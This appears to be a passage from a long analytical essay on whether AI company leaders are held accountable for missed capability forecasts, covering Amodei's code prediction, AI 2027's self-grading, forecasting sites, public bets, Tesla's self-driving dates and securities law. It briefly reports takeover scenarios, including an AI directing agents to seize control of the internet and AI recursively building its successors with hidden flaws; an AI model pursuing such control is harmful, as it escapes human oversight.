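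Arvind Krishna of IBM, who had predicted that AI would write 20 to 30 percent of code, was much further off than Amodei if judged only by Anthropic. Amodei also deserves credit for the less quoted part of his answer, that programmers would still be needed. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to CNBC figures cited by Infobae.

This defence is weak because the date was the informative part of the forecast. Plenty of people in 2025 expected AI to write more and more code. Amodei also predicted that it would write 90 percent within six months, which took two to three times as long at Anthropic. If a software firm had planned its hiring around September 2025, it would not have helped much that the forecast was right about the direction of the trend. The same defence would excuse almost any forecast about a rising share, because a share that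 keeps rising will eventually pass 90 percent.

The defence is even weaker for code in general. A study in *Science*, which Nolan cited in January 2026, found that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions that US users posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is at the top of Krishna's range. The share has probably risen since that code was posted, but the evidence for 90 percent across the industry is still guesses like Daring Fireball's.

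### The forecasts falling due now

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish, in Nolan's paraphrase. The window runs from July 2026 to January 2027. This claim is much bolder than the one about code, because it includes the design and security decisions that he had reserved for people in 2025. It is also easier to defend afterward, because "most" and "all" are very different outcomes, "might" allows for either result, and a system that works from start to finish could still have an engineer approving each step.

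By November 2026 the evidence was mixed even at Anthropic, where engineers were still directing and reviewing Claude's work. Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026) reported that Cherny had told CNN software-engineering jobs would start to disappear before the end of the year. He thought the job title might become "builder", and said he couldn't predict how long the change would take. CNN noted that the occupation still existed, though its tasks had changed. The deadline for the forecast is 31 December, but "start to disappear" is so vague that a few layoffs could fulfil it.

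Anthropic's larger forecast was that it expected "powerful AI" to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei, its chief executive, uses the phrase for systems that match Nobel laureates across many fields and can do any job a person does remotely at a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months. The company's date was at the early end of his own forecast in March 2025, when he gave a range of two to four years. That range began in March 2027, about when the company's window closes.

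Since October 2026 Anthropic has said a good deal about what AI will do and very little about when. In a passage from its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and quoted in KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026), the company said it believed that AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", but gave no year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, took the core of the business plan to be "closing the loop", in which each Claude helps to build the next until AI improves itself. By his account Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. That makes the company's success depend on automating research, but doesn't set a date for it.

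The listing gives Anthropic a reason to say little. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reported that the company declined to answer a columnist's questions about the prospectus, citing the quiet-period rules that restrict what companies may say before they sell shares. The prospectus includes the usual cautions, such as that Anthropic can't assure investors it will achieve its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's benefit. It also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This is weak evidence that the company fears a penalty for late forecasts, since Amodei has made enemies for many other reasons, but it does show that the company thinks his standing is worth money.

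Individuals have given dates more freely. In September 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reported that Amodei and Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, both thought something terrifying could happen within months. That forecast is too vague to check. Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said superhuman AI could arrive in 15 months, according to UNIAN's *Придется жить на пособия*, and stressed that this was his personal view. UNIAN's report came after Coxon's departure, so Lin's date falls around the end of 2027 or later. If he meant roughly what Anthropic means by powerful AI, his date is about a year later than the company's.

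Anthropic's date has not passed, so its forecast hasn't missed yet. In October 2025, Redwood's author worried that if it did miss, Anthropic would admit the error late or not at all instead of revising the date during 2026. None of Anthropic's statements about the prospectus revises or repeats the date.

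## Who grades AI leaders' predictions

If early 2027 passes without the powerful AI that Anthropic forecast, someone outside the company will probably have to point that out before anyone can hold it against Anthropic. In AI, bloggers, users of forecasting sites and forecasters who grade themselves do most of this checking. They check many predictions, but few made by the heads of AI companies.

### Tallies of other people's predictions

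Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions*, part of an annual series on the forum LessWrong. She calls her selection a convenience sample and prefers specific, near-term claims because she can check them sooner. She judged one prediction correct, one partly correct and ten false or mostly false. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, who said no single AI system would complete more than four of a set of challenges by the end of the year. Nine of the ten false or mostly false predictions overestimated AI. The tenth was Taylor's own prediction from 2023 that language models would still fail some word puzzles that are easy for people.

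The twelve statements don't show that five in six predictions by AI leaders fail. Taylor warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI. Only two of the statements came from heads of large AI companies, Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI. Both predictions failed, but two are too few to generalise from.

Taylor also ignores how confident people were. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. Taylor marked this false. Under the logarithmic score, a sceptic who had put the chance at 5 percent would beat McLau by log₂(0.95/0.40), or about 1.2 bits. That is roughly the penalty Redwood gave Amodei for his miss on code.

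One reader disputed the verdict on Amodei. Taylor had worded it as "False in the relevant sense" because she thought the number of lines was the wrong measure, but the reader thought lines were a natural way to measure the amount of code. Taylor answered that merged code at big technology companies was a better test, and she expected AI's share of that code to be below 90 percent. The reader also doubted that judging Amodei by Anthropic's own code was as generous as Redwood had assumed, because firms that write routine software might get a larger share of it from AI than a laboratory doing original work. The two still agreed that Amodei had probably been wrong.

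Taylor also lists predictions that come due later, including several by company leaders. The table gives seven claims from her post, with artificial general intelligence shortened to AGI.

| Speaker and year | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human next year", probably | End of 2025 | Mostly false, according to Taylor |
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year, or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
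| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, 2025 | AI writes "most of the code" for certain projects at Meta, in 12 to 18 months | 2026, in Taylor's list | Ungraded |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI, 2025 | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Ungraded |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2025 | AGI "during this president's term", probably | January 2029 | Not yet due |
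| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI that can invent its own scientific hypotheses, in 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |

Musk's two claims are nearly the same prediction a year apart. He made the second before the first had fallen due, and he went from "probably" to "for sure". The model of overlapping predictions implied that leaders who exploited a lack of punishment would behave like this, but so would a sincere optimist. Zuckerberg's claim would be easy to settle if Meta published one percentage and explained how it counted. OpenAI's claim is so modest that a critic would struggle to show it had failed.

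Other tallies focus on commentators. AI Prophecy Index (2025), an unsigned website, tracks 56 predictions by three people who write about AI's future. One of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Another reviewer has published a two-year scorecard of his essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected models to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. The reviewer left that prediction open, with 18 months to run, because nobody had demonstrated AI doing research alone from start to finish. The reviewer also did not count AI revenue as a success, despite favourable headlines, because it was well behind the figure Aschenbrenner had sketched.

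Long essays are easier to grade than interviews because they put many dated claims in one place. Chief executives scatter their predictions across podcasts and conference talks. One of Taylor's readers suggested writing a program that would collect the predictions of about 100 prominent people in AI and have a language model prepare them for checking.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

Some forecasters grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its editors grade them in the following edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if a partial success counts as half. Self-graders can also find that they expected too little. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) grades ten forecasts from that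 January five months ahead of schedule, partly because AI seemed to have overtaken some of them already. One was that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, though whether it had done so turned out to be more ambiguous than the forecaster first thought.

The most elaborate self-grading is of *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than people at everything, by December. The team's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 percent,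 about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

The overall score depends heavily on the averaging method. The mean pace over all 15 predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category instead, which made their forecast look worse. They got between 58 and 66 percent and reported about 65. They also admitted that a graph they had shared contained an error. The length of coding task that AI can complete had grown at 0.66 times the pace in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model.

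In the scenario, AI starts to take over research in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, moving the start to December 2027. The team then pushed the date to mid-2028 because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

A reviewer at the newsletter Second Thoughts thought the 65 percent score was too generous, because the team gave itself only 17 percent on the scenario's most important quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might predict that research speed will rise from 1.3 times normal to 1.5, and later decide that it went from 1.1 to 1.3. The gain matches the forecast, but measured from the original starting point there has been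 no progress. The reviewer corrected the article in two places. Getting the starting point wrong is still an error, though, and Lifland conceded that the speed-up figure is more of an educated guess than a measurement.

In the summer of 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, with a central figure of 75. Progress may have moved somewhat closer to the predicted pace, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the team had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts that had proved inaccurate. The team said its biggest error was its prediction about public attention to AI, because the survey it had chosen to track this showed no rise.

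The same update includes a forecast that readers can test before its date. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that AI could replace the programmers once the speed-up reaches about 20 times. On those numbers, the speed-up should be 3 times after five months, 5 times after ten, and 20 times after about 21. If it is still 2 times after ten months, that would be strong evidence against the forecast long before its final date. But the evidence he weighed for the present speed-up ranged from 1.04 times, in a METR study, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff, so graders would first have to agree on how to measure it.

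The team also made its forecasts harder to refute. Since that update, it has estimated when AI milestones would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how much governments might slow development. As a result, a late milestone will not count against the forecast if laboratories pause for safety reasons.

### Did admitting errors cost the forecasters anything?

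The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) tracks Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance of AGI. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared and the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035. The year in the title, 2027, was the single most likely year, not the median. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median two years later, partly because of corrections to the team's model. On episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), he credited outside critics with finding some of the model's faults, though he thought one of them was too dismissive of such forecasting in general.

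Newspapers reported the change widely and, according to the team, inaccurately. The post names articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror. Some implied that the team had been confident of 2027. Others compared the title year with the default output of a new model on the project's website and treated the result as Kokotajlo's view. The model's default output used Lifland's numbers, which put superintelligence in July 2034, according to his statement in Taylor's list. Compared with the scenario's December 2027, that looks like a delay of six and a half years, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved back by less than three years.

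Kokotajlo's reputation seems to have survived the delay to his timeline. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which carried the Guardian's text, called him "a leading artificial intelligence expert" in the sentence that reported the delay. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said he still mattered because he had anticipated the rise of chatbots in a 2021 blog post. Lifland told AXRP that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median, but that the reaction to the scenario had been mostly positive. Lifland is hardly neutral, though, and newspapers have their own reasons to call the subject of a story a leading expert. A chief executive might also fare differently, because Kokotajlo's team makes forecasts for a living and gains credit for candour that a company raising money might not.

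### Forecasting sites and panels

Forecasting sites set the rules for judging a prediction before its date arrives. Metaculus, the best known, invites the public to put probabilities on questions with written rules for resolution. Its AI questions concern general milestones, such as the parity of human and machine intelligence, on which Kokotajlo gave a forecast in 2018. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts. Taylor's list includes their forecasts that AI's share of American electricity use will rise from 1 to 7 percent by 2030 and that the share of working hours in which people use AI will rise from 2 to 18 percent. It will be years before statistics can settle these forecasts, and none of these questions tests a target that OpenAI or Anthropic set.

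The questions in the shorter survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* resolved within about a year. The respondents, outsiders with nothing to sell, expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the result was 81 percent. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

Smaller sites have tested OpenAI's target more directly. FutureSearch (2026) posed a question about the research intern milestone, using a definition that OpenAI did not write and that requires an "autonomous" system. After OpenAI declared success in September, the site gave only a 43 percent chance that the milestone had been met under that definition.

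On Manifold, users trade with play money, and the person who poses a question normally resolves it. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* asks when AI will do "intern-level" machine-learning engineering, meaning that one could use a model instead of hiring an intern, for instance to turn a paper into rough working code. One option was that this would happen by 1 January 2026. In May 2026 that option was still unresolved and traders gave it 75 percent, so they were betting on how somebody would eventually judge a period that had already ended. Another question relies less on such judgment (Manifold, 2026). It asks whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will publicly state by the end of 2027 that an AI ran a $10 million training run without people approving the individual steps. A company could do this without announcing it, so the question tests disclosure as much as automation.

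A single analyst has examined Anthropic's date in a similar way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines powerful AI precisely enough for the prediction to be proved right or wrong, and puts the chance of it by early 2027 at around 6 percent. Its author gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had also predicted intermediate steps. If the date passes without powerful AI, critics will have a definition written before the miss, though by a sceptic.

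### Public wagers

Both sides of a bet must agree on a test and a judge, and the loser pays whether or not the press notices. In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Taylor marked the prediction false, and her post doesn't mention anyone taking the bet.

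Geby Jaff, founder of the start-up Archivara, found someone to bet against his prediction that AI research will soon be mostly autonomous. According to Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three agreed judges will review the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026 and decide whether AI agents did most of the work after receiving a single high-level goal. The loser pays $1,000. Because the stakes are even, Jaff should think he has a better than 50 percent chance of winning, but traders put it at 11 percent. If they are right, he can expect to lose about $780, though the publicity may be worth that to a founder.

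Other bets run for years. Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at odds of 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour, that within five years AI could write number-theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* for at most $100,000 each. If those odds mean that he wins three dollars for every dollar he risks, he needs only a 25 percent chance to break even, so the bet doesn't show that he expects to win. Michael Druggan made a $1,000 bet, which Litt will settle on 31 December 2030 by judging whether AI has produced any interesting mathematics.

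None of these wagers involves the head of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Declining a bet would be weak evidence that a leader was bluffing. When the forecaster Ajeya Cotra reviewed her own 2025 predictions for Planned Obsolescence, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but asked whether any terms could suit them both, since he could invest his money and she could borrow. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy soon may do better to borrow now than to wait years for a payout. A thousand dollars would also matter little to a billionaire, who has far more at stake in what investors believe.

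### Speed, gaps and the press

Famous predictions with short deadlines are graded fastest. The Information judged Amodei's code forecast days before it expired, Redwood followed the next month, and Taylor graded it in her tally for the year. OpenAI graded its own intern target on the day it announced the result, and Gear Live objected the next day. Less famous claims can go ungraded indefinitely. None of these graders has published a verdict on Zuckerberg's forecast about Meta's code or on OpenAI's "very small discoveries". Taylor also did not grade the second half of Amodei's answer, that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year.

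It is harder to establish whether the press reports misses as widely as forecasts. A proper test would count the articles published in the week after a forecast and in the week after its deadline, and compare their prominence. The available cases are mixed. News sites did report that Amodei had missed, but they also repeated his later claim that he had been right. Kokotajlo's revision made headlines in national newspapers, which exaggerated it. But he had announced the new date himself, which gave reporters an event to cover. When a leader says nothing as a deadline passes, reporters have no such event unless someone has kept track of the date, as Daring Fireball did with Amodei's.

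## What repeated misses have cost company leaders

Elon Musk has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas for a decade, and journalists have kept lists of them. Most people who follow the company know that the dates slip. His record is therefore a good test of the last two conditions for a penalty: whether the audience blames the speaker, and whether he is harmed when they stop believing him.

### A decade of dates for self-driving cars

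Tesla has sold a driver-assistance package under the name Full Self-Driving since October 2016. The car steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Musk has repeatedly said that cars would soon drive without this supervision.

| When and where | What Musk said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015, *Fortune* interview | Complete autonomy in about two years | Not reached by the end of 2017 |
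| October 2016, call with reporters | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive by then |
| February 2019, podcast of the investment firm ARK | "Feature complete" self-driving that year | A few customers got a test version for city streets in October 2020 |
| April 2019, investor event | Over a million robotaxis the next year, "for sure" | None in 2020 |
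| January 2021, earnings call | Cars would drive more reliably than people that year | Drivers still had to supervise |
| January 2022, earnings call | He would be "shocked" if cars weren't safer than human drivers that year | Drivers still had to supervise |
| July 2023, earnings call | Better than human drivers by the end of the year | Drivers still had to supervise |
| October 2024, launch of the Cybercab | Customers' cars would drive unsupervised in Texas and California in 2025 | Customers still had to supervise |
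| January 2025, earnings call | A paid driverless service in Austin in June | Service opened on 22 June with an employee in the front passenger seat |

The Austin service came closest to success, but Tesla met the date by keeping a person in the car. All the wrong predictions were too early. On the July 2023 call, Musk referred to himself as "the boy who cried FSD" and then gave another date, so he knew that his listeners remembered the earlier ones.

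### Shares, sales and staff

Tesla's share price shows no sharp drop at the end of 2017. In the simplest repeated game, investors would have stopped believing Musk then, and the company would have lost whatever their belief was worth.

| Year | Share price at year end | Price of the package at year end | Cars delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $14 | $3,000 | 76,000 |
| 2017 | $21 | $3,000 | 103,000 |
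| 2019 | $28 | $7,000 | 368,000 |
| 2020 | $235 | $10,000 | 500,000 |
| 2021 | $352 | $10,000 | 936,000 |
| 2022 | $123 | $15,000 | 1.31 million |
| 2023 | $248 | $12,000 | 1.81 million |
| 2024 | $404 | $8,000 | 1.79 million |
| 2025 | $450 | $8,000 | 1.64 million |

*Share prices are adjusted for later splits. In 2016 and 2017 buyers also had to pay $5,000 for a more basic package.*

Tesla's shares rose more than eightfold in 2020, the year Musk had said would bring a million robotaxis. Investors had other reasons to buy, since Tesla also had its first full year of profit and joined the S&P 500. The shares lost about two-thirds of their value in 2022, when Musk missed again. But that year interest rates also rose sharply, technology shares fell in general, and Musk sold billions of dollars of Tesla stock to buy Twitter. Similar misses came with large gains in 2020, 2021 and 2023, which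 makes it hard to blame the 2022 fall on the missed date.

Musk's companies had no more trouble raising money either. Ten days after the April 2019 event, Tesla announced a sale of shares and convertible debt that raised up to $2.7 billion. It sold roughly $12 billion of new shares in 2020. In June 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI, raised $75 billion at a value of about $1.77 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was the largest first share sale on record until Anthropic's. SpaceX's buyers were paying for rockets and satellites as well as AI, and had little reason to care about cars.

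Sales of Tesla's Full Self-Driving package add a little support to the idea of a penalty. Tesla raised the package's price until September 2022 and then cut it by almost half. In October 2025 the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that about 12 percent of Tesla's current fleet had paid for it. Weak demand could mean that buyers had stopped believing the promise, or that they believed it but didn't think the car's present abilities were worth $8,000. Tesla was also cutting the price of its cars in the same period, and it had introduced a monthly subscription that made buying the package outright less attractive.

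Low sales of Tesla's Full Self-Driving package also limited what the broken promise cost the company. In January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought the package, and joked that he was glad not many had.

Some Tesla engineers left. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2017 that members of the company's driver-assistance team had objected to the October 2016 announcement, and that one had resigned over what he considered reckless decisions. These engineers could judge the claim before its deadline at the end of 2017.

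Customers can punish Musk by not buying Teslas. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) compared American counties with more and fewer Democratic voters and estimated that his political activity lost Tesla at least a million car sales between October 2022 and April 2025. No comparable estimate exists for his missed dates, and one would be harder to make because no obvious group of counties minded them more.

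In November 2025, Tesla shareholders approved a ten-year pay plan for Musk worth up to about $1 trillion in shares, with more than 75 percent of the votes cast in favor. One of its milestones is a million robotaxis in commercial operation. If Musk misses it, he doesn't get the shares tied to that milestone, so shareholders don't need to trust his word. The milestone and its ten-year window suggest that investors hadn't given up on the robotaxis but didn't take Musk's dates at face value.

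### Forecasts, puffery and statements of fact in court

The quickest legal penalty Musk has faced was for a claim about the present rather than a prediction. In August 2018 he wrote on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him, and within two months he and Tesla had agreed to pay $20 million each, and he had agreed to step down as Tesla's chairman. In 2023, however, a jury in a separate investor lawsuit found him not liable.

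American law is more lenient with promises about the future. Courts don't impose liability for puffery, which is talk so vague or so plainly promotional that they assume no reasonable investor relies on it, such as a claim to have the best technology in the world. A date is too specific to be puffery, but it may fall under the safe harbour for forward-looking statements in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. In a private suit, the safe harbour protects a listed company and its executives if they identified the statement as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also protects them if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false, so it can protect an executive who names a date with no idea when the product will work.

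In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, filed in February 2023, investors claimed that Musk and the company had misled them about self-driving. On 30 September 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the complaint but let them amend it. She held that statements about Tesla's plans and timetable were protected forecasts, and that the investors hadn't shown other statements to be false or adequately alleged that Musk knew of any falsehood. Another group of investors sued in Texas in August 2025, after Tesla's first robotaxis made driving errors in Austin and its shares fell about 6 percent in two days. Their case was more about the technology's risks than its delays.

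Buyers of the package have got further, partly because the safe harbour doesn't apply to consumer claims. They also rely on a statement of fact, Tesla's October 2016 claim that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin let fraud and negligence claims go ahead, and on 18 August 2025 she allowed two groups of California buyers to sue as a class. Their common questions included whether the cars lacked the necessary sensors and whether Tesla had ever been able to demonstrate a long drive without a human. Her order awarded no money and came almost nine years after the announcement. With the discount factor of 0.8 used earlier, a loss nine years away counts for about 13 percent of its size when the speaker makes the claim.

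California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in July 2022 of misleading the public with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. An administrative judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the judge's finding, put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot to market its cars in California, and in February 2026 the department said it would not suspend sales.

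In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, the largest award, over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. *Lamontagne* was the only one of these cases that directly challenged Tesla's timetable, and the challenge failed on the complaint the judge considered.

### The exception for a first share sale

The safe harbour covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did so in 2025, when Amodei and Altman named their dates. The statute also excludes forecasts "made in connection with an initial public offering", a company's first sale of shares to the public. But an investor suing Amodei over his forecast about code would still have needed a loss, and the value of Anthropic's shares was multiplying.

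The rules are stricter in a public offering, where buyers can recover losses if the prospectus contained an untrue statement of an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), a sentence beginning "we believe" isn't untrue merely because the belief turns out to be wrong. But the company can be liable if it didn't hold the belief, if the sentence contained a false fact, or if the company misled a reasonable reader by leaving out facts about the basis for the belief.

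Anthropic's executives readily gave dates for their predictions before the company filed to go public. In May 2026, co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Less than four weeks later, the company confidentially submitted its draft IPO papers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In September, Amodei warned that an AI able to direct many agents in seizing control of the whole internet might exist within six to twelve months. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* presents that warning alongside the prospectus, in which the company says only that progress could outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

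The passages on research automation that reporters have quoted from the prospectus also give no dates. In a line Nolan quoted, Anthropic writes that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that if AI came to build its own successors, flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect.

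An amended prospectus of 2 November came closest to a forecast. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for sharp, AI-driven acceleration in progress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reported that the company said it might soon reach this threshold, citing internal measurements and expectations for its next models. The company said no current model had crossed it, though it was still evaluating the data. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* also reported Anthropic's admission that it had failed to notice a large acceleration in its own research in time, and could fail again.

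A prediction that something "may soon" happen could never count as a miss. But the sentence also asserts that internal measurements exist and point in that direction, which is a factual claim that an investor could challenge under *Omnicare*. A lawsuit could force the company to produce the measurements, which no journalist can do. 凤凰网 noted the sceptics' reply that a prospectus is also a sales document, so a warning of very powerful models may be advertising. The absence of dates doesn't show that Anthropic's founders doubted the dates they had given earlier, because lawyers would probably have kept dates out either way.

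OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It was worth $852 billion when it announced its confidential filing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it would be ready to list in 2027 but gave no timetable, according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026). If OpenAI lists that year and includes its March 2028 target in the prospectus, the target date will arrive while buyers can still sue, since they have up to three years from the offering. Investors would then have a financial reason to challenge a late or generously defined automated researcher, and the power to demand documents. OpenAI can avoid this risk by leaving the date out of the prospectus.

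### Money at the AI companies after known misses

The deadline for Amodei's forecast about code passed in September 2025, and The Information called the forecast a failure that month. Anthropic raised money shortly before he made the forecast and several times afterwards.

| Date | Value of Anthropic | The code forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Amodei made it a week later |
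| September 2025 | $183 billion | It expired eight days after the announcement |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | Five months overdue |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | Eight months overdue |
| November 2026 | About $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting all potential shares | True at Anthropic since September, if the prospectus measures the same thing |

Revenue grew about as fast. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters. Booked revenue also rose, from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), and to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as The Tech Portal reported.

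OpenAI has no comparable miss, because it declared its research intern finished on time. It was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, and in late September it was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A month later, AI Central noted, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion and the amount it sought to raise from $30 billion to about $20 billion. The target valuation fell by about 11 percent, and the Nasdaq 100 had fallen roughly 10 percent from its October peak, so the market's decline accounts for nearly all of the cut.

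None of this shows that misses are harmless, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth if Amodei had kept quiet in March 2025. Its rivals aren't good comparisons, since they sell different products and their leaders make forecasts too.

Better products can also hide the penalty for a missed forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is worth $100 billion if its forecast comes true and $80 billion if it doesn't. Investors think the chance of success is 20 percent, so they value it at $84 billion. The forecast fails, which alone would lower the value to $80 billion, but over the same six months better products raise it by a fifth, to $96 billion. An outsider sees a 14 percent rise and concludes that investors didn't mind the miss.

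Investors may also never have believed the date, possibly because of what other technology leaders had said in the past. If they gave Amodei's forecast a 2 percent chance in the same example, they would have valued the company at $80.4 billion, and the miss would have cost it only $0.4 billion. A leader can therefore lose a great deal by being disbelieved even if the company's value doesn't fall when the date passes.

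Business news did move prices. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's implied value on prediction markets fell about 4 percent when its third-quarter revenue came out, even though growth had slowed only to around 45 percent over three months. He attributed the slowdown partly to customers disliking several of its models.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34 percent above the offer price, and then slipped to about $99. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that investors worried about the cost of computing and whether future returns would justify it. Research automation is part of how Anthropic hopes to earn those returns, but the investors it quoted didn't mention forecasts.

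Anthropic's public shareholders can only sell if they are disappointed, because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes and a trust elects four of the seven directors. But the founders own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 5 percent fall would cost them about $7.5 billion on paper. They can't sell for up to 365 days, and most other existing holders can't for up to 180. Anthropic's date for powerful AI, late 2026 or early 2027, comes before either period would end at its longest. The last-period problem is therefore weaker for this forecast than the timing of the offering suggests, except for holders whose shares are released early.

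### How to isolate a penalty

An event study measures how a share price moves when news arrives, after allowing for the rest of the market. If r is the share's return on the day and m is the market's, the abnormal return is

AR = r − (α + βm),

where α and β come from the share's usual relationship with the market. On 10 October 2024 Musk launched the Cybercab and promised unsupervised driving in 2025. Tesla's shares fell about 9 percent the next day, while the S&P 500 rose 0.6 percent. If Tesla usually moves twice as far as the market and α is close to zero, the expected return was 1.2 percent and the abnormal return about −10 percent. Investors may have doubted the new dates, or they may have been disappointed to hear nothing about a cheaper car. The length of the window matters too. Tesla's shares rose about 8 percent on the first trading day after the Austin service opened and lost about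 6 percent over the next two, a gain of less than 2 percent in all.

Small penalties would be hard to detect in share prices. Suppose a share's daily abnormal return varies by about 3.5 percentage points for unrelated reasons. An average over ten misses then has a standard error of 3.5/√10, or 1.1 points, so a researcher could be confident only of effects larger than about 2.2 percent, or $24 billion for a company worth $1.1 trillion. Detecting an effect of half a percent would take about 200 misses.

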